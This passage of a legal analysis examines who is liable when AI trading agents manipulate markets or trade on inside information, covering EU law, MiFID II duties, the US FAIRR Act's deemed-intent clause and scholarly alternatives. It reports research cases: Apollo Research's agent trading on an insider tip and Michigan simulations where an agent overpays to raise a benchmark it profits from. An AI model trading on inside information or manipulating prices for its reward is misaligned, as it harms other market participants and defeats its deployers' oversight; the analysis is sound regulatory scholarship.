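The court held that when someone with inside information trades in the shares concerned, a regulator may presume that the person used that information, though the accused may rebut the presumption. Bloomberg Law's *ECJ Ruling In Spector Photo Group Case Clarifies No Mental Element Required* (2010) explains that the regulator need not prove the person used it "with full knowledge". The introduction to the Regulation repeats the rule, although Kinander (2019), in *Ten Years After*, thought EU law had changed enough since the judgment to justify checking whether the presumption still fitted.

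The presumption would be powerful against WhiteStone, the firm in Apollo Research's experiment. Sally had the tip through her work, so the firm arguably possessed it, and the firm then bought the shares. Whether she forwarded the message deliberately or by mistake would not matter. WhiteStone would have to show that the tip played no part, perhaps by rerunning the agent without it. In the standard scenario, however, the rerun would more likely confirm the regulator's case.

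The Regulation's defence for companies resembles the one in the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 and suits agents just as badly. A firm's procedures must ensure that the "natural person" who decided to trade did not have the inside information, and this requirement also covers any other natural person who may have influenced the decision. Sally had the information, and she influenced the trade by showing the agent the tip.

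The presumption is weaker if only the agent had the information. Suppose it finds an unpublished merger document on a badly secured website and no employee sees it. The European Court of Justice reasoned that people who trade are normally aware of what they are doing, so their intention can be inferred from the facts. That reasoning makes little sense for a firm whose staff knew of neither the document nor the trade. Because the document did not reach the firm through anyone's job, the regulator would also have to show that the firm knew, or ought to have known, that it was inside information. A court could find that the firm knew by attributing the agent's knowledge to it, but the Spector judgment does not require that.

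### Duties of firms that trade by algorithm

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Firms must test and monitor their systems, limit the orders those systems can send, and have controls to ensure that nobody can use them for market abuse. More detailed rules, known as RTS 6, require firms to monitor for manipulation, carry out an annual self-assessment and be able to cancel all open orders at once.

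In February 2026 the EU's securities regulator explained how it expects national authorities to apply these rules, in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing is not binding, but it answers several questions that learning agents raise:

- A system counts as algorithmic trading if a computer determines the timing, price, size or another feature of an order, even if a person approves each order before it goes out.
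- Retraining a machine learning component may be a material change, after which the firm must test the system again. Many small adjustments can add up to one.
- A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with these rules, and should be able to switch the algorithm off without the vendor's consent.
- The firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

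The guidance on retraining is hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning in the market, because the agent may change slightly after every trade. A firm could confine the learning to a separate copy and release each new version only after testing it, but the agent would then adapt more slowly. The guidance on explanation is easier to follow, because a firm could describe what its agent does in a range of market conditions without explaining every number in the network. For detecting manipulation, that description is probably more useful than an explanation of the numbers.

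Brokers also have compliance duties. If a client with direct electronic access to a trading venue is not itself an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for the client's compliance with the algorithmic trading rules. Ordinary app-based accounts may not count as direct electronic access, but Article 16 of the Regulation still requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to have systems for detecting suspicious orders and to report them without delay. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, since it does not treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

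### Whether the rules deter manipulation

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl doubted that European law was ready for such agents. They argued that regulators may struggle to detect manipulation by self-learning systems, that learned strategies are opaque and therefore hard to explain afterwards, and that it is unclear who should be held responsible. A strict law will not deter a firm that does not expect regulators to detect the manipulation, explain it or hold the firm responsible.

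Article 12(1)(a) addresses part of the criticism. A regulator can show that an agent's layered orders were misleading without explaining why the agent placed them, much as the FCA proved its case against Da Vinci without seeing the traders' algorithm. The responsibility of the firm that deploys the agent is also fairly clear, even if that of the engineer or the vendor is not. On these points, there is a good case that EU law has already closed the gap, at least for regulators' fines.

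Their point about detection is much stronger, and removing the intent requirement does not address it. Da Vinci kept about £323,000 from the scheme after costs and the traders' share, and the court ordered it to pay £1.46 million. On those figures, a firm would expect to profit from manipulation if it put its chance of being caught below about 22 percent. A trading venue reported the traders after noticing their orders, but an agent that spread its orders across several venues and brokers would be harder to spot.

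The opposite worry is that a test based on effects catches honest traders. Market makers cancel most of their orders, and the Regulation's defence would rarely cover them, because no regulator has formally accepted everything they do. But they should not normally need the defence. The lawful market maker in the worked example of spoofing gave a true signal, because it was willing to sell. The indicators of manipulation that Snowden used include orders that change the best price and are removed before anyone executes them, but under the express terms of the rules, such signs do not prove manipulation on their own.

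Accidents are a better example of the problem. Knight Capital's faulty software moved prices sharply with orders that nobody wanted to place. Read literally, Article 12 would make that market manipulation. Regulators have other rules for such cases and tend to use them. When a Citigroup trader's mistake set off a brief crash in Nordic shares in 2022, UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million for poor controls, not for manipulation. But regulators choose whether to show this restraint, and a firm whose agent malfunctions in Europe cannot count on it.

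## The FAIRR Act and its alternatives: proposals on who should be liable

Unlike the EU's approach, the best-known US proposal for trading agents would have kept intent in the definition of manipulation but treated whoever deployed an AI model as having that intent. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed this in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), known as the FAIRR Act. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote. The new version they introduced in August 2026 appears to omit this provision.

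Most of the 2023 bill concerned financial stability. It required a council of US financial regulators to report within 180 days on the threats from AI and the gaps in existing rules. It also allowed courts to triple the civil penalty for securities violations that involved deepfakes. Section 7, on liability, was only two paragraphs long.

### Section 7 of the 2023 bill

Section 7 of the FAIRR Act would have added a new section 42 to the Exchange Act. Its first paragraph applied to any person who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model. That plainly includes a trading firm that runs its own agent and a private user who connects one to a brokerage account. "Indirectly" might also include the manager who ordered the deployment, or a broker that hosts the agent, as Robinhood does. Several people could be liable for the same trade, and the bill did not specify how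 to divide liability among them.

It is less clear whether a developer that merely licenses a model "causes" its customer to deploy it. Jack Solowey, the Cato Institute analyst who opposes developer liability, assumed that the clause covered AI providers. A narrower reading has some support, because the second paragraph of section 7 uses the word "developer" and the first does not. But a company that sold a finished trading agent, with instructions for connecting it to a broker, would struggle to argue that it had not caused anyone to deploy the agent.

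Anyone the clause covered would have been "deemed to satisfy" any requirement of scienter, other state of mind or negligence in the federal securities laws, so the SEC would not have had to prove what anyone knew. This would have met both the purpose requirement of section 9(a)(2) and the scienter requirement of section 10(b). The clause would not have affected the Commodity Exchange Act, which is not a securities law. Its spoofing ban would still not have covered an agent that layered orders in copper futures, as Coscia's software did, if no person intended the cancellations.

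The clause also dealt with attribution by making the deployer liable as if it had placed the orders itself. This could have mattered a great deal in private lawsuits, because since the Central Bank decision investors have been unable to sue a company that only helped with a securities fraud. The clause would have treated the deployer as having committed the fraud directly.

The deployer's liability extended to "any outcome resulting from the use of such model", which goes well beyond an agent's own actions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a false press release about a small company, posts it and sells shares at the higher price. The price rise is an outcome of using the model, so the chatbot's deployer would be deemed to have intended a fraud that the user planned.

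A deployer could avoid all of this liability by taking "reasonable steps to prevent such acts, practices, conduct and outcome". The bill's one example was establishing, maintaining and enforcing written policies reasonably designed to prevent securities violations. Because the bill's wording was that the steps "may include" such policies, a court could accept other precautions or decide that policies alone were not enough.

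Written policies suit a firm with a compliance department, but a court would have to decide for itself what was reasonable for a private user with $5,000 in an account. In a letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats mention some possible safeguards, including limits on funding and order size, approval of trades, and transaction logs. A user who had switched off such safeguards would have a weak claim to the exception.

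The second paragraph of section 7 would have stopped developers from using contracts to escape civil liability for design defects and breaches of implied warranties, where these led to a securities violation. An implied warranty is a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale unless the contract excludes it, as software contracts usually do. Deployers would have benefited most, because a trading firm that paid a penalty because of a defective agent could have sued the vendor, whatever the terms of the licence.

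But the paragraph created no new right to sue. Other traders who lost money to the agent would normally have no contract with its developer, and product liability law would rarely cover their losses.

### Why the bill was close to a negligence rule

Rauterberg argues that the bill would essentially have replaced scienter with negligence for anyone who used AI. He also describes the clause as strict liability with a defence of reasonable caution. Strict liability alone holds people liable for harm however careful they were, but this defence would have released careful deployers and left only careless ones liable, much as negligence would.

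The choice between those descriptions affects who loses when evidence is missing. In an ordinary negligence case, the SEC must prove that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Courts usually expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, so under the bill the firm would probably have had to prove that it did enough. A firm that tested its agent thoroughly but kept no records could have lost.

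The bill would also have imposed heavier consequences than ordinary negligence does. A firm that violates section 17(a)(3) through carelessness has committed a lesser violation than fraud. Under the bill, the same firm would have been treated as a deliberate manipulator, open to private lawsuits under section 10(b) and to the higher penalties reserved for fraud. Rauterberg prefers lighter sanctions where the law requires less proof, but the bill reduced the proof required without reducing the sanctions.

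### Two firms that raise a benchmark

The benchmark example from the Michigan experiments shows how much the exception would have mattered. Suppose two firms each hold the contract in that example, and each firm's agent overpays for 2,100 shares to raise the benchmark. Each firm makes $4,900 after its trading loss, and the other party to its contract loses $7,000.

The first firm had tested its agent in a simulated market that reacted to orders. It kept the contract out of the agent's reward and had an employee review the trades every evening. Then a software update mistakenly added the contract to the reward, and the agent, which was still learning, began to overpay. The employee noticed the large purchase that evening and stopped the agent.

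This firm would probably have qualified for the exception, though the SEC could have argued that a careful firm would have tested the update too. If the exception applied, the SEC would again have to prove scienter, which nobody at the firm had. The firm might keep its $4,900, and the other party would have no obvious way to recover its loss.

The second firm included the contract in the agent's reward from the start, ran no tests and had nobody monitor the agent. Its compliance manual forbids employees to manipulate prices but does not mention the agent. Under present law, this firm has a good chance of defeating a claim under section 10(b), because carelessness is not scienter. The 2023 bill would have treated the firm as having scienter, and a manual that nobody applied to the agent would hardly have counted as a reasonable step. The SEC would still have had to prove a manipulative act,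 in this case that the purchases sent a false signal about the price.

The bill would therefore have made the most difference to careless firms that did not know what their agents were doing, because firms that did know probably already count as reckless.

### The trouble with deeming intent

The clause works less well where intent is the only thing that makes an order wrongful. The lawful market maker in the worked example of spoofing offered 9,000 shares and cancelled the offers when the price fell. If an agent did the same and the law supplied the purpose of inducing others to trade, which section 9(a)(2) requires, quotes cancelled for honest reasons would start to look like a violation.

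The exception does not obviously help, because a market maker takes no steps to prevent such cancellations and has no reason to. A court would surely try to avoid this result, perhaps by requiring proof that the orders gave a false impression before applying the clause. That test would be close to the EU's, but Congress would have given the court no guidance on applying it.

The bill might also have encouraged firms to automate their trading with software that fell outside its definition of AI. That definition came from a 2020 statute and covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. A hand-written program with a few fixed rules might fall outside it, and the SEC would then have to prove scienter in the ordinary way. Two firms sending identical orders could therefore face different legal tests because their software worked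 differently.

### The 2026 version

In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced that he would reintroduce the bill and described its subject as AI-generated content that could disrupt financial markets. The new version, S. 5358, followed on August 6.

PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a bill tracker's summary, gives the fullest public account of the bill. According to this summary, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on AI for securities issuers, brokers, dealers, security-based swap dealers, and self-regulatory organisations, which include the stock exchanges. The rules would require these firms to test and monitor their AI, keep humans involved, control the AI's permissions, and set out when staff must escalate a problem. The bill would also make clear that using AI does not let a firm break or avoid securities law. The council of regulators would have to report on threats including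 market manipulation and autonomous agents.

The summary does not mention deemed intent or reasonable steps. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) also suggests that the 2023 liability clause is gone. The record's list of US Code provisions cited in the bill includes those on the council, credit unions and housing finance that the 2023 bill would have changed. It omits the two citations that the earlier bill used for section 42 and the tripled penalties.

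This is not conclusive, because a list of citations doesn't show the bill's full text, and PRIA puts the SEC rules under a heading that includes the word "liability". The clause is probably gone, but some form of it could remain elsewhere in the bill.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and appears not to have received a vote by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Other senators want to go further in a different field. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

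The statement that AI is no excuse would do little about manipulation that nobody intended, because the SEC would still have to prove scienter. A firm that denies scienter is arguing that the SEC has failed to prove part of its case, rather than asking to be excused.

The new SEC rules would matter more, because a firm could break them without intending anything, as Knight broke the Market Access Rule. If the careless firm in the benchmark example were a registered dealer, the SEC could penalise it for skipping the tests before its agent bought any shares. But PRIA's list of covered firms does not include investment advisers or private users, and it would include a developer only if it was also, for example, an issuer. A firm like Athena might therefore have no duty under the rules. The rules would also be unlikely to help the other party to the benchmark contract, since investors generally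 cannot sue a broker or dealer just for having poor controls.

### What legal scholars have proposed

Legal scholars have suggested several other ways to deal with manipulation that no person intended. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher of Duke University argues that the law should focus less on the trader's state of mind and more on the harm. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale propose holding the people behind an AI system to objective standards. Rauterberg, whose ideas grew out of the work with Barr, Shearer and Wellman, prefers rules that do not depend on intent, backed by lighter sanctions and more supervision.

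The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises a proposal by Tom Lin of Temple University to rely on enforcement by existing agencies. The simplest alternative is to make deployers strictly liable.

| Proposal | Who pays | What a regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRR Act (2023) | Whoever deployed the model or caused its deployment | Every part of the violation except the state of mind, unless the deployer took reasonable steps |
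| Fletcher | The firm or trader behind the algorithm | Harm to the market, with less weight on intent |
| Ayres and Balkin | The people and companies that design, deploy or use the AI | Conduct that falls short of an objective standard |
| Rauterberg | Mainly trading firms, with brokers and exchanges as gatekeepers | Trading that a rule forbids, or inadequate controls |
| Lin | Asset managers, brokers and similar firms | A violation of present law, including scienter where it applies |
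| Strict liability | The deployer | That the agent's trading had the prohibited effect |

#### Liability for harm

Fletcher argues that a law requiring proof of what the human behind an algorithm intended does little to deter firms, because they have little reason to expect punishment under it. A rule based on harm would also remove the advantage that current law gives to a firm that never looks at its agent's trading.

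Lawful trading also does harm. A pension fund that must sell a million shares today pushes the price down for everyone else who is selling, and nobody thinks the fund should compensate them. Intent used to distinguish the pension fund from the manipulator, so a rule based on harm needs another way to tell them apart.

Regulators would also have to look for harm outside the market where the agent trades. In the Michigan simulations, outsiders with contracts tied to the benchmark lost money, while the other traders in the market gained. A regulator that counted only losses in that market could conclude that the agent's trading had benefited everyone.

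#### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin see AI systems as risky agents that have no intentions but act on behalf of people who do. They argue that using an AI system instead of hiring a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. They develop the idea mainly for defamation and copyright, so applying it to trading extends their argument.

A court applying an objective standard could require reasonable care from the humans, with a result much like the 2023 bill's. Or it could presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and hold its principal responsible. Under that presumption, the careful firm in the benchmark example might be liable despite its testing, because the court would judge the agent's orders rather than the firm's precautions.

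Foreseeability alone would be too broad a test for trading. An index fund that buys heavily at the close can foresee that it will push up the closing price, but it buys because it has to match the index. A better test would be whether the order made sense apart from its effect on prices. The benchmark agent fails this test, since without the contract its purchases would have lost $2,100. The layered offers of 9,000 shares in the spoofing example also fail, because the trader did not want to sell those shares. The market maker's offers pass, because selling 9,000 shares at those prices was worthwhile in itself.

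The most serious objection applies to criminal cases. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for deliberate homicide because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person "intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts", and they might have concluded that the prosecution did not have to prove intent. The same objection would apply if prosecutors relied on the deemed state of mind in the FAIRR Act. Congress can create offences that do not require intent, but when a crime does require it, prosecutors must prove that the defendant actually had it. Congress would have much more freedom with civil penalties.

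#### Rules about conduct, with lighter sanctions

Rauterberg expects AI to act at a speed and scale that will make case-by-case regulation impractical. He proposes shaping firms' incentives earlier and focusing less on intent. He thinks this will be easier for trading than for online speech about investments, because exchanges and brokers already stand between traders and the market.

US law already contains a rule of this kind. Rule 105 of the SEC's Regulation M generally prohibits a trader from selling a share short in the five business days before a public offering is priced and then buying shares in that offering. The short sales could push the offering price down, but the SEC does not have to prove that they did or that the trader intended them to. In September 2013, the agency announced cases against 23 firms under the rule, for a total of more than $14.4 million, an average of about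 $630,000 each. It typically seeks repayment of the profit plus a penalty, and traders do not go to prison for honest mistakes.

A comparable rule for benchmarks might bar anyone with a large contract tied to a benchmark from making more than 20 percent of the trades that set it. A developer could build that limit into an agent, which is much easier than teaching the agent what manipulation means.

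But an agent rewarded for profit would trade up to the limit. In the benchmark example, it could still buy 225 shares at $101 alongside the 900 that other traders exchange at $100. This would raise the benchmark by 20 cents. The contract would pay $2,000 and the purchases would lose $225, for a profit of $1,775. The rule would cut the profit from $4,900 by nearly two-thirds, but the scheme would still make money. A lower limit would reduce the profit further, but it would also obstruct more funds that have an innocent reason to trade.

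If a regulator catches this scheme once in every ten attempts, it has to take more than $49,000 each time to make the unrestricted version unprofitable. Rauterberg's approach can work with smaller sums only if supervision catches more violations or prevents them, so the quality of brokers' and exchanges' monitoring is at least as important as the wording of the rule.

#### Heavier penalties, one case at a time

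Lin takes nearly the opposite view. He sees case-by-case enforcement as an advantage because agencies can adapt faster than Congress can legislate. He wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties from financial firms for misconduct involving AI, but to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it.

His model is the "culpability score" in the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations. A company starts with five points, which means a fine of between one and two times a base amount. An effective compliance programme can take off three points, which lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.8 times that amount. This gives firms a financial reason to test their agents before anything goes wrong.

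Critics of this approach object that it leaves firms uncertain about what the law requires and can punish the same violation more harshly at one firm than at another. Lin accepts that agencies would need to publish clear guidance. A more basic problem is that his proposal keeps the scienter requirement. Athena would have paid more under it, because its managers' emails proved fraud. The careless benchmark firm would pay nothing extra, because a tripled or quadrupled penalty applies only if the SEC can prove a violation.

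### Negligence and strict liability compared

A calculation shows how the main rules would affect a firm's decisions. Suppose an untested agent has a 10 percent chance of manipulating the market in a given year and causing other people to lose $5 million. Testing costs $200,000 and reduces the chance to 2 percent. Assume also that regulators catch every violation and that a liable firm pays the full loss.

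| Rule | Firm's expected cost without testing | Firm's expected cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Scienter, if nobody at the firm notices the manipulation | $0 | $200,000 |
| Negligence | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 |

A firm that cares only about money will skip the tests if the law requires scienter, but will run them under negligence or strict liability. Strict liability costs a careful firm $100,000 more than negligence because the firm still pays for the 2 percent of cases that testing does not prevent. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss.

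The extra $100,000 affects whether the firm uses the agent at all. If the agent would earn $250,000 a year from honest trading, a careful firm makes $50,000 under negligence and deploys it, even though other people can expect to lose $100,000. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to lose $50,000 and would not deploy it. This is the best economic argument for strict liability, because a court can ask whether a firm tested its agent properly but is poorly placed to decide whether the firm should have used an agent at all.

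Both rules are weaker if regulators miss most violations. At a detection rate of one in four, skipping the tests adds only $125,000 to the firm's expected penalties, so the firm saves money by skipping them even under strict liability. A duty to test is less affected by missed violations, because an inspector can check whether the tests took place without having to detect manipulation. On this point, the SEC rules in the 2026 bill could achieve more than the liability clause, which appears to have been abandoned.

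#### The cost to market makers

Strict liability would threaten market makers more than it would most firms, because they place and cancel so many orders. In the worked example of spoofing, an honest market maker earned $20 by trading 1,000 shares across a two-cent spread. Suppose a regulator wrongly treats one such round in 100,000 as manipulation and fines the firm $1 million. The expected cost is $10 a round, half the profit. To recover it, the market maker would have to widen the spread from two cents to three, so ordinary investors would pay for the regulator's errors.

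The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about cartel law in United States v. United States Gypsum (1978). It refused to allow criminal convictions based only on the effect of manufacturers' conduct on prices, partly because businesses might avoid useful conduct that was close to what the law prohibits. A market maker's cancellation of quotes is useful conduct of this kind.

The size of the problem depends on how often regulators make mistakes. European regulators already apply a test based on effects, and market makers still operate in Europe. This suggests that a carefully applied test need not drive market makers out. It is weaker support for strict liability in private lawsuits, because traders who have lost money, and lawyers working for a share of the damages, have less reason than regulators to avoid doubtful cases.

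#### Punishment without fault

Strict liability also raises a question of fairness, because a firm could be punished even after taking every reasonable precaution. US law sometimes accepts this for minor offences. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to subordinates. He was fined $250, but a prison sentence on the same evidence would seem unfair.

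Fairness is a much weaker objection to taking back the profit. In the benchmark example, the firm that tested its agent was not to blame for the overpayment, but it did nothing to deserve the $4,900. Congress could let courts order a deployer to return such gains without proof of fault, and reserve penalties for careless firms. The 2023 bill's exception removed all liability for a careful firm, including any duty to return the profit.

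This compromise would not fully compensate the other party to the contract, who lost $7,000. The remaining $2,100 went to the people who sold shares to the agent at $101, who had also done nothing wrong. Making the firm pay the whole $7,000 would be stricter, but can be defended as a cost of running the agent, much as an employer pays for accidents its drivers cause.

The comparison with an employer fits private users less well. A trading firm can test its agent, insure itself or spread an occasional loss over thousands of trades. A customer who typed "earn the best return you can" can do little of this, and under strict liability might owe many times what the account holds. If Congress wanted someone to pay regardless of fault, the broker that hosts the agent would be a better choice, because it sees the orders from every such account and can raise its fees to cover the cost.
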